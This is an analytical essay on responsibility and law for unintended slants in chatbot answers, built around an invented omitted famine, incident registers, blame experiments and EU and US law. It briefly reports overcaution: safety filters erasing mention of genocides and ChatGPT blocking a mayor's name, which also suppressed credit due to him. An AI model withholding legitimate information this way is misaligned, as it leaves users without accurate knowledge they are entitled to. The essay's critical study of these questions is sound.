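The difficulty lies in how the registers work. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose 29 criteria for reports, seven of them mandatory, chosen from 88 candidates that included the date of occurrence. The OECD's own monitor finds incidents in news reports, though the OECD plans to let people submit their own. Perset and colleagues describe the separate AI Incident Database as an index of harms and near harms from deployed AI systems, and say that people review each incident before adding it. According to the Digital Safety Research Institute, two of its researchers helped to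 draft the OECD's definitions, drawing on their work developing the database. Similarly, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events and identifies them by their effects.

Such registers work well for a case like Air Canada's chatbot, which, as Shao recounts, misled a customer about bereavement fares. The case has a date, a system and a victim, and it made the news. The missing famine has no starting date and involves several companies' systems. Most of the people affected don't know they missed anything, so they won't report it. A journalist would have little to write about until a researcher published a count, and the obvious date to enter would then be the study's date.

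The number of entries in a register therefore depends on how visible a harm is as well as how common it is. Similarly, road accident records include collisions but not early deaths caused by exhaust fumes. Epidemiologists count those deaths by comparing populations.

A taxonomy of harms lists kinds of risk instead of events, so it doesn't need dates. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles risks from many earlier lists, has a category called "Pollution of information ecosystems and loss of consensus reality". In the 2024 definitions that Mollema quotes, this means highly personalised misinformation that shows people only what matches their existing beliefs. The missing famine is almost the opposite, because the statements are true and nearly everyone gets the same ones. Another category, "False or misleading information", covers incorrect or deceptive information that AI systems spread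 inadvertently. This definition is clearly about false beliefs, although a history without the famine could be called misleading.

The airstrike figures are easier to place. They fit "Unequal performance across groups" because their accuracy depends on the user's language. Mollema matches his kinds of injustice with the repository's categories in a table, which he says isn't exhaustive. Erasure, the concept he adds himself, isn't named in the table, but the broader class of hermeneutical injustice is.

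### Whether new names improve measurement

A sceptic could object that researchers are naming these effects faster than they are measuring them. Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism* (2026), adds "ontological hermeneutical injustice", in which models treat minority perspectives and rare patterns as statistical noise. This is very close to what Miragoli and Mollema describe. Someone could learn all three names without learning how often the effects occur. Mollema tries to limit the list by admitting a concept only if it has a "key differentiator", but this rule checks whether definitions differ, and they can differ even if nobody could tell the cases apart in practice.

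People can't count something until they have a concept of it. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, researchers couldn't survey how many women had experienced it. Similarly, an auditor who counts only hallucinations would give all million histories a perfect score. A new name is therefore useful if it leads someone to count effects that the older names don't cover.

Epistemic conformism meets this standard well. In the example of Rome's fall, we can measure how far the chatbot favours what is already common by the gap between the share of invasions in the training text and their share in its answers. This also shows that Miragoli's account exaggerates, because a perfectly trained base model would have no such gap.

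Epistemia is harder to measure. Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose testing whether a system withholds judgment when it should, and whether its conclusions follow real causes when these no longer match the usual associations. These tests are useful for models, but epistemia also concerns readers who stop evaluating what they read. Researchers would have to detect that by observing whether people who use chatbots check fewer sources than they would without them.

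Dogkas at least makes a testable claim, that the filtering of minority views isn't a technical bias engineers can resolve. But some of the narrowing is clearly reversible, since Zhang and colleagues undid much of it in creative writing by changing the prompt. Dogkas could reply that even the base model's variety reflects the majority's text.

Erasure is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about change over time. Researchers would need to know how often people in Ghana used concepts such as okra before chatbots became common, and how that changed afterwards among heavy and light chatbot users.

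## Who is morally responsible for a distortion nobody intended

Suppose a school tells its pupils to use a chatbot for a project on a country that suffered a famine. Historians there have written about the famine for decades in their own language, but the chatbot follows English sources, most of which leave it out. The example is invented, but Wright and colleagues found a similar tilt towards English Wikipedia articles for most of the countries they compared. Nobody at the school, the publishers or the provider wanted the pupils to miss the famine, so it is hard to say who is to blame.

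### Which conditions of blame fail

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists knowledge, control and causal connection as standard criteria for holding someone responsible. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist meets all three, because he knew what a red light meant, could have braked, and caused the injury.

In the school's case, causation is the easiest condition to meet. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count an actor as causally responsible for an event if it was one of several causes, even a minor one. They suggest asking whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the event. Suppose it takes 800 English articles on the country to drown out local sources, and there are 900. Deleting one article would change nothing. But any 800 of them are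 enough and 799 are not, so each article is a necessary element of some sufficient set. By this test, all 900 authors helped to cause the gap in the pupils' knowledge, as did the engineers who collected the articles and the teacher who set the project.

It would be absurd to blame all these people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that blame requires a faulty action as well as causation. Writing an accurate article on a country's steel industry is not a faulty action.

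Most of the contributors also lack control. An author can't decide what a provider does with her article, and a rater who compares a few hundred answers can't change what the model was trained on. The provider has much more control, since it chooses the training text, the guidelines for raters and the product settings. But it can't train on testimony that no archive has scanned unless it pays for the scanning.

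At first, nobody meets the knowledge condition, because the slant is invisible until someone compares many answers. But ignorance excuses only people who couldn't reasonably have known better, and a provider can make that comparison at any time. Its excuse gets weaker over time, while the woman who wrote the steel article is still excused.

### Too many contributors

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. He objected to blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known little, and to blaming the whole organisation, which excuses each person in it.

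In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the list for machine learning. The other three barriers are that developers treat "bugs" as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and software companies own their products but use terms of service to deny responsibility for them. In the school's case, the provider could call the missing famine a known limitation of language models, the teacher could blame "the algorithm", and a notice telling users to check important information could shift responsibility to the pupils.

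### Whether there is a responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a distortion, there are too many candidates for blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave no candidates, because the machine isn't a moral agent and its programmers can't foresee what it will do after it has learned from data. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his description of this responsibility gap, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

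This argument works better for one answer than for a million. The provider can't foresee whether the next pupil's answer will mention the famine. But if each answer independently has a 95% chance of omitting it, the number of omissions in a million answers will almost certainly be within 700 of 950,000. A provider that has measured the rate can therefore predict the distortion accurately, and can change the training or the settings to reduce it.

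Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that responsibility gaps exist. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) sets out the reasoning. If we can trace responsibility to people, we can hold them responsible, and there is no gap. If we can't, and machines aren't fit to be blamed, then the demand that somebody be responsible was mistaken, and there is still no gap.

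The second half of this argument is less convincing for chatbots. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), points out that a responsibility gap exists only where nobody is responsible and somebody needs to be. The movements of the planets leave no gap, on his account, because nobody needs to answer for them. A chatbot is a product that people designed, sell and could change, so it seems reasonable to expect someone to answer for it.

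*Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with Tigard that people hold each other responsible all the time despite gaps in knowledge and control. A father who forgets to collect his daughter from school didn't choose to forget, but he still owes her an apology. However, the paper criticizes Tigard for not clearly explaining what justifies such practices. It justifies them on the grounds that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. That would be a reason to demand an explanation from the provider even if its past ignorance was excusable, because the provider might then test its answers more carefully.

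Kiener thinks the real problem is an abundance of responsibility. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the family an explanation, and it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes more generally that people are answerable for a harm if they contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has some such obligation. Many people are then answerable, and it is impractical to call them all to account but unjust to pick a few arbitrarily.

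The obligation leaves fewer candidates for responsibility in the school's case. The provider and the school had a duty to guard against slanted chatbots, but the steel article's author, who also contributed, did not. Kiener also suggests that those with more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer and may be the right people to ask first. That eases his dilemma a little, but an explanation from the provider wouldn't by itself add the famine to the next pupil's answer.

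### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) offered a way to decide who should help repair a harm without first finding someone to blame. Her example was sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, who organised a chain of small factories and people sewing at home. The retailer had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners could often truthfully say that they were close to bankruptcy and that competitors would undercut them if they paid more.

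Young uses the term "liability model" for the usual practice of singling out an agent who caused the harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. She keeps this model for clear wrongs, such as when managers hire thugs to beat workers. But she adds a social connection model for structural injustice. Under this second model, everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process, including shoppers who have done nothing blameworthy, shares a responsibility to change it.

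The liability model treats harm as a departure from normal conditions, whereas Young asks whether the normal conditions are acceptable. Her question fits the school's case, because a provider that trains on whatever text is plentiful is following ordinary industry practice. Responsibility in her model is also mainly forward-looking, because the harm is still going on. Closing one sweatshop achieves little if two more open elsewhere, and one shopper's boycott changes nothing, so people can meet this responsibility only by acting together.

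*Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes the responsibility in Young's model as political, as opposed to moral or legal, so the model partly changes the question of who is morally responsible. It also applies only if the distortion is an injustice. Young defines structural injustice as a process that puts large groups under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while it benefits others. The omission of a famine from a country's history is much less serious than a 16-hour shift in a locked factory. The best case for calling the omission an injustice is probably that foreigners decide matters such as aid and asylum using accounts that the country's own historians had little part in writing.

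### Who should do how much

People who share responsibility can bear different amounts of it. In the 2005 paper, Young says that people with more power over the process have more responsibility, and leaves the rest for later. Orange Pill Wiki's *Responsibility for Justice* lists four measures from her 2011 book of that name: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Privilege here means how much someone benefits from the process, interest how much they stand to gain from changing it, and collective ability how easily they can act with others. The table applies these measures to the school's case.

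| Who | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | High: chooses text, raters' guidelines and settings | Earns money from the chatbot | Low, since few customers notice the gap | High: has staff and money, and can work with rivals |
| Data suppliers | Moderate: choose which collections to offer | Earn fees | Low, unless buyers ask for balance | Moderate |
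| English-language publishers | Moderate: choose what to commission and translate | Gain influence and sometimes licence fees | Low | High: have trade associations |
| Publishers in the country | Low: can digitise their work and make it easy to find | Gain almost nothing | High: the answers ignore their work | Limited by money |
| School | Moderate: chooses the chatbot and sets the task | Saves staff time | High: its pupils learn a poorer history | High if schools buy together |
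| Pupils | Very low | Finish their homework faster | High, but they don't know it | Low |

The provider has the most power to repair the slant but little to gain from it, and for the country's publishers it's the other way round. Young accepts that victims of an injustice share responsibility for ending it, though she doesn't blame them for it. On her view, even an archive that can't afford a scanner would share this responsibility. Sweatshop workers have the strongest interest in change and know the most about their factories, but she argues that they need support from people in stronger positions where they can't organise freely. Similarly, the country's historians know best what is missing, but they need the provider to act on it.

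Data suppliers are easy to overlook when assigning responsibility. Lawfare reports that AI companies are buying exclusive collections that may have an outsized and unrepresentative influence on what models learn, and cites Google's bid in bankruptcy court for Spirit Airlines' data. Because few outsiders can examine such a collection, its seller has a stronger duty than the publisher of a public website to say whose records it contains.

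The school has more influence than it may think. Young cites the Milwaukee Common Council, which voted unanimously in 2003 to require that city staff's clothing come from manufacturers that met several labour-rights conditions. A group of schools could similarly ask providers, before buying, how their chatbots treat other countries' histories. A school that forces pupils to use a tool also takes on some of the responsibility the pupils would have had if they had chosen it.

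The four measures don't come with weights, so they can't settle every dispute. For example, they don't determine whether an English-language publisher with moderate power and a large income from licences has more responsibility than a school with similar power and no profit. Young also admits that most people take part in far more structural injustices than they could work to change. The measures are more useful for showing where an excuse is weak. A provider can't plausibly say that it is only one contributor among thousands when it controls more of the process than any other contributor.

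### Whether "structural" excuses the provider

Shared responsibility for the future can make it too easy to forget who did what in the past. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down the culpability of American voters, who chose to continue the Iraq war when they re-elected George W. Bush. Calling a distortion "structural" might likewise play down the culpability of AI providers.

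Vidotto argues that such distortions usually come from training, incentives and gaps in the record, not from an intention to deceive. He objects to his own argument that someone who votes on the basis of a slanted answer about Gaza or Ukraine suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Providers may also find the explanation comforting, since it lets them say "it's not our fault, it's statistics".

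He replies that the distinction affects which remedies will work. If a company lies, regulators can look for evidence of intent and punish the company, but fining one provider for a bias in the written record won't remove the bias. He also denies that a lack of intent excuses providers. Once research has documented a limitation, he considers a provider negligent if it keeps presenting its answers as neutral or lets institutions rely on them for important purposes without proper warnings. He says the same of a provider that knows persuasive training can reduce accuracy, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, and still optimises for persuasion in elections, courts or schools without disclosing it.

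This reply is sound but limited. Negligence means failing to take a reasonable precaution, so the charge depends on what the provider could have done and at what cost. Warning users that answers rely mostly on English sources would cost almost nothing, while collecting and checking every country's local histories could be very expensive. A provider that gave the warning would escape part of the charge, even though most answers would still omit the famine.

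A provider's responsibility also depends on what the research documented. A provider that knows models favour English sources doesn't yet know about the gap in its chatbot's answers about this famine. That knowledge is enough to make it careless if it doesn't test answers about other countries, but leaving this gap becomes careless only after a test or a complaint about this country. If providers had no duty to test, they could avoid blame by never measuring anything. Schools can be negligent too, if they know about the slant and still make the chatbot the only source for a history project.

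Vidotto's charge therefore fits within the liability model, which Young never wanted to replace. That model covers providers that know of a problem and ignore reasonable remedies. Young's social connection model is still needed for problems that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care, such as the shortage of digitised local histories.

### What users owe

Porter and colleagues argue that a duty should be achievable with the abilities and support a person has. They consider it unrealistic, for example, to expect the driver of a self-driving car to take over instantly. Telling the pupils to check the chatbot's answers would be easiest for everyone else, but a pupil who has never heard of the famine can't notice that it is missing. Vidotto concedes that teaching people to use AI critically isn't enough where a school or employer imposes the tool. And a pupil who does read about the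 famine in a library helps only herself, because the next pupil gets the same answer.

Users arguably have duties too. McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* builds on Young's work and argues that justice isn't only the business of states, and that individuals have a responsibility to take part in global civil society. Users also influence chatbots, because their ratings can help train later models and some of them republish what they read, like the teacher who put her worksheet online. A user whose family comes from the country may also know something about its history that nobody at the provider does.

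The two positions are compatible if users' duties depend on what they know and do. Someone who publishes a history written by a chatbot should check it against other sources, as she would any text she puts her name to. Someone who notices that the famine is missing should report it, ideally with others, since a school can ignore one parent more easily than a hundred. A pupil who only asks a question for her homework owes very little.

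### Whom people blame in experiments

Philosophers mostly agree that AI systems can't be morally responsible, but many other people blame them. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), which deals with AI-assisted bail decisions, reports earlier findings that people assign responsibility to AI systems, though less than to humans. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence from Noh that ordinary people spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI.

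Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who gets this blame when people can no longer assign it to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases of unintentional harm involving generative AI. The cases were a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

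In the first round, 36% of the mock jurors assigned some blame to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, some of that blame often went to the victim or the user rather than to the company. Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage, and found it in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it.

Suppose a juror assigns 40% of the blame to the company, 20% to the user, 10% to the victim and 30% to the AI. If she then divides the AI's share among the others in proportion to their own shares, the company gets 57%, the user 29% and the victim 14%. The user and victim now carry more blame, even though the juror hasn't changed her mind about how they compare with the company.

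The cases may also have encouraged leakage. Nguyen and colleagues designed them to put the likely division of fault close to thresholds in American law, so the victims had made mistakes too. In the fake kidnapping, for example, Mrs V's TikTok videos made voice cloning possible, and Mr V didn't verify the story. Jurors might have shifted less blame to a victim who had done nothing careless.

Earlier experiments give mixed results on whom people blame. Nguyen and colleagues describe one, based on publicised AI failures, in which participants judged the AI's conduct more harshly when the failure broke a moral rule, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In a study by Awad and colleagues, when a person and an automated system shared the driving and both made an error, people blamed the system less than the person. Franklin and colleagues, however, found that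 people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Blame may also differ from the duty to pay. Participants in a study by Lima and colleagues held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

In the mock-juror study and the driving experiments, each harm involves an identifiable event and usually a victim who can complain. The pupils in the school's case have lost no money and don't know that anything is missing. Nobody has tested how people would assign blame for a gap that appears only across thousands of answers. If people reasoned as the mock jurors did, some would blame the chatbot, and on learning that it can't be responsible, they might decide that the pupils should have checked.

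## What the law can and cannot reach

The mock jurors could start by dividing the blame, because every case they read already contained a loss. A real claimant first has to show a harm that the law recognises. Under most laws on speech and faulty products, that means identifying a person who suffered and the statement or defect that caused it. A claimant can do this when a chatbot calls an honest man an embezzler, but would struggle if 950,000 of a million short histories left out a famine and each history was defensible on its own.

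### Defamation needs a false statement about somebody

Defamation law protects reputations. In the United States, a claimant generally must prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about him to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and damaged his reputation.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), what appears to be the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output ended in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT made up an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, Mark Walters. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost on three independent grounds.

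One reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output for fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) points to ChatGPT's warnings about inaccuracy and to Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed it. According to Gibson Dunn, which defended OpenAI, the other two reasons were that Walters couldn't prove fault and couldn't recover damages. The firm had argued that OpenAI wasn't even negligent, because it led the industry in reducing hallucinations and warned users about the rest.

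The court's finding on fault matters most for structural distortions. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court refused to hold a company liable for every hallucination just because its model hallucinates. A provider can therefore know its overall error rate quite precisely without being at fault for any particular error. But the ruling came from a state trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

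In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who had earlier brought and then dropped a similar case against Meta. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports his claim that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. The decision doesn't mean Starbuck will win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes Delaware's rules for getting a case past this stage as unusually permissive.

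Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately engineered a bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that an AI can review its own programming. A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, since it could be another hallucination. Internal documents would be much stronger evidence, but if they showed that Google engineered the bias on purpose, the bias wouldn't be structural.

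A German court went further in 2026. Google's AI Overviews had falsely tied two Munich publishers to scams, and the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court didn't accept that this removed liability. It gave less weight to users' duty to check than the Georgia court did. The ruling was not yet final in June.

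American law might allow the same result. Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from liability for what other people post. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the statute doesn't protect a company whose own program creates the accusation.

None of this helps with the histories of the famine, because they make no false claims about anyone, and the Munich ruling depends on false claims about two identifiable companies. The dead also generally can't sue, and a court would normally consider the survivors' descendants too large a group for any one of them to claim that a statement was about her.

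The threat of a lawsuit can even cause an omission. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually helped expose the bribery. Blocking his name prevented ChatGPT from defaming him, but also from crediting him for this.

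### The right to accurate data about oneself

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate (Article 5) and gives people a right to have false data about themselves corrected (Article 16). Both articles apply even if the data hasn't damaged anyone's reputation.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used the accuracy rule against OpenAI. In 2024 it filed a complaint for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of two of his children, and mixed this with true details such as his home town.

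Article 16 also covers some omissions, since it lets people demand that a company fill in incomplete data about them. A famine survivor could perhaps use it if a chatbot's biography of her left out her years of testimony. But she couldn't use it to change a history of her country, because the GDPR covers only information about identifiable people. The GDPR also doesn't apply to the dead, so nobody could invoke it for the people who died in the famine.

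### Products that injure

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove negligence.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) pointed out that a draft counted non-material losses only when they resulted from damage on this list. The final text keeps that limit.

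Suppose a patient has an unnecessary back operation because a chatbot never told him that the pain usually goes away. His injury may not count as harm from a defective product because, according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar claim under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A future court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like the newspaper column or a software malfunction.

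Readers of the histories would fail before that point, because none of them has an injury. If each of the 950,000 readers lost ten cents' worth of knowledge, the total would be $95,000, but nobody would sue over ten cents. A collective action can combine small losses, but someone would still have to set a dollar value on not knowing about a famine.

A second directive, on AI liability, would have allowed legal claims over some violations of fundamental rights. Wachter and colleagues doubted that it would help with misleading but harmless-looking answers, because these violate none of the rights it listed. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

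### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues propose the term "careless speech" for AI text that these laws don't cover. Such text answers a factual question, would reasonably be taken as true by an average user, and has at least one of seven faults: it contains false claims, draws its sources from a single viewpoint, leaves out vital context, shows no uncertainty, gives no references, cites texts that don't support it, or summarises its sources wrongly.

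The third fault matters most here because it covers answers that are correct but incomplete, such as a history that omits the famine.

But the definition applies to one answer at a time. In the example, 40% of historians' short histories also leave out the famine. If the omission makes a chatbot's answer careless, it would seem to make theirs careless too. Wachter and colleagues concede that observers can justifiably disagree about particular outputs. A definition based on rates would avoid some of these disputes, because a 95% omission rate is clearly worse than a 40% rate even if no single omission is clearly wrong.

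They then searched EU law for existing duties to tell the truth. Freedom of expression doesn't create one, because it also protects incorrect statements unless they infringe someone else's rights. The European Court of Human Rights has also declined to arbitrate historical fact, with exceptions such as Holocaust denial. The duties they found apply only to particular professions and institutions.

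| Who has the duty | What it requires | Why it hardly reaches a chatbot provider |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | Not misleading customers about products | A history answer isn't an advertisement |
| Journalists | Reliable information | The provider would have to count as a journalist |
| Researchers | An honest search for knowledge | It might bind a company's laboratory but not its chatbot |
| Schools | "Objective, critical and pluralistic" teaching | The duty to ensure this falls on states |
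| Archives and libraries | Accurate records and care for cultural heritage | The rules are national and cover particular institutions |

Wachter and colleagues consider archives and libraries the most promising model for general-purpose chatbots, because people increasingly use chatbots to look things up. European archive law also has ideas that apply unusually well to the famine, such as a "duty to remember" grave abuses. The rule for schools may matter sooner, because if a state must ensure pluralistic teaching, parents could ask why its schools rely on a chatbot that gives only foreigners' version of a country's past.

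The best precedent they found is a German case about Google's autocomplete. When people typed a businessman's name, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology". The suggestions came largely from other users' searches, and Google had never claimed they were true. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice nevertheless held that users expect such suggestions to have some real connection to the name. People arguably expect even more of a chatbot that answers in full sentences. But Google had to act only after someone notified it of a violation, and the businessman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation.

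Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to draw on diverse and representative sources instead of relying on how often a claim appears in the training text. They would also have to consult local people on contentious topics and report publicly on how they did so. This duty would directly address one cause of the missing famine.

### Who would decide what is true

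A law that punishes falsehood can discourage people from speaking at all. In 2012, the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a general duty to tell the truth would meet the same constitutional objection. Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about the death of a boy who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does.

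The proposed duty would apply to companies that build chatbots, so people could still say false things themselves. Wachter and colleagues compare it to rules that limit business for the sake of public health or the environment. This partly answers the objection, but users also have an interest in receiving information. A company that fears a penalty for every bad answer about a massacre can easily avoid that risk by refusing to answer. Wachter and colleagues warn that safety filters can already erase mention of genocides in this way.

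The harder objection is that an official would have to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues reply that no public or private body should be the "sole arbiter of truth". They argue that the law should address how a provider arrives at its answers without prescribing the answers.

This helps less than it seems to, because somebody still has to decide which sources are representative and whom to consult. Local historians include those employed by the government that caused the famine. If a regulator requires more weight for rare accounts, denials of the famine will gain weight along with survivors' memoirs. Any rule for telling the two apart again requires a judgment about the facts.

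A duty to measure would be easier to defend. A regulator could require a provider to publish how often its answers mention certain contested events, and which countries and languages its sources come from, without deciding what the right figure is. Historians could then debate whether mentioning an event in, say, 5% of answers was acceptable.

### Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act

The EU already has a law of this kind for very large online services. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to assess the systemic risks from their design, functioning or use, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. These duties apply even without a claimant or a false statement.

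Wachter and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the DSA would apply to companies such as OpenAI. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* calls it the first chatbot to be designated this way. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function. The designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but it brings extra duties, including a yearly outside audit, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with them. Fines for violations can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

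The Digital Services Act does not list harm to public knowledge as a risk by that name. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* mentions illegal content, minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Article 34 of the Act also names civic discourse and, among the fundamental rights, freedom of information and media pluralism. An omission that affects a country's debate about asylum could plausibly come under civic discourse, but this would be harder to argue for an omission about the fall of Rome.

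Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and how this affects publishers' visibility. They also see a case for including the ordinary chat function, which often answers without searching the web, as a "related system". If the Commission disagrees, the law could cover ChatGPT's answer to the same question about the famine when it searches the web but not when it answers from its training.

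The designation also gives vetted researchers the right to request OpenAI's internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers the right to use whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites. For ChatGPT, vetted access is more useful than public access because most conversations are private. With suitable privacy protections, researchers could count omissions in the answers people received instead of relying on test questions.

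The main weakness is that OpenAI makes the first assessment and chooses what to look for. An auditor may confirm that it followed a sound procedure even if no one asked about the 1930s. As Wachter and colleagues point out, the DSA also doesn't require services to find and correct inaccurate outputs. A provider could report the risk, add a notice that answers may be incomplete, and argue that this was proportionate.

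### The most capable models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model has to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The missing famine probably doesn't count as a systemic risk. The definition includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole", which sounds broad enough to cover a loss of public knowledge, but the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Ortu and colleagues found softened accounts of atrocities in medium-sized models, so the slant doesn't depend on advanced capabilities.

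The code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance, names a still narrower set of risks. It requires signatories to examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The last concerns people's beliefs, but the code defines it as the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour through means such as persuasion and deception. That might cover a model that someone uses to sway an election, but an omission that nobody planned is hardly strategic. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to society as a whole, so a provider could choose to study the loss of knowledge, but the code doesn't single it out.

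The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't appear to have used these powers over slanted or incomplete answers in their first two months. OpenAI now has duties under both laws, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties don't correspond exactly.

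### Deceptive and unfair business in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 34, but its consumer protection law is more flexible than defamation law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without waiting for a victim to sue.

An omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions about a product. The FTC's case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, concerned the company's claims about its product. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said in 2025 that independent tests had found 53% on general text. A provider that advertised its chatbot as a complete and neutral guide to history, while knowing about the 95% omission rate, might face a similar case, but one that promised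 only a helpful assistant that can make mistakes probably wouldn't.

An unfairness claim doesn't depend on advertising. The FTC has to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Readers can't avoid an omission they don't know about, and the FTC has long held that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. Of these American rules, this one comes closest to covering the total harm from a million answers. But the FTC usually means harm to people's money, health or safety, and it excludes speculative harm. The harm to the back-pain patients who paid for needless treatment would fit the rule much better than the harm to readers of the histories.

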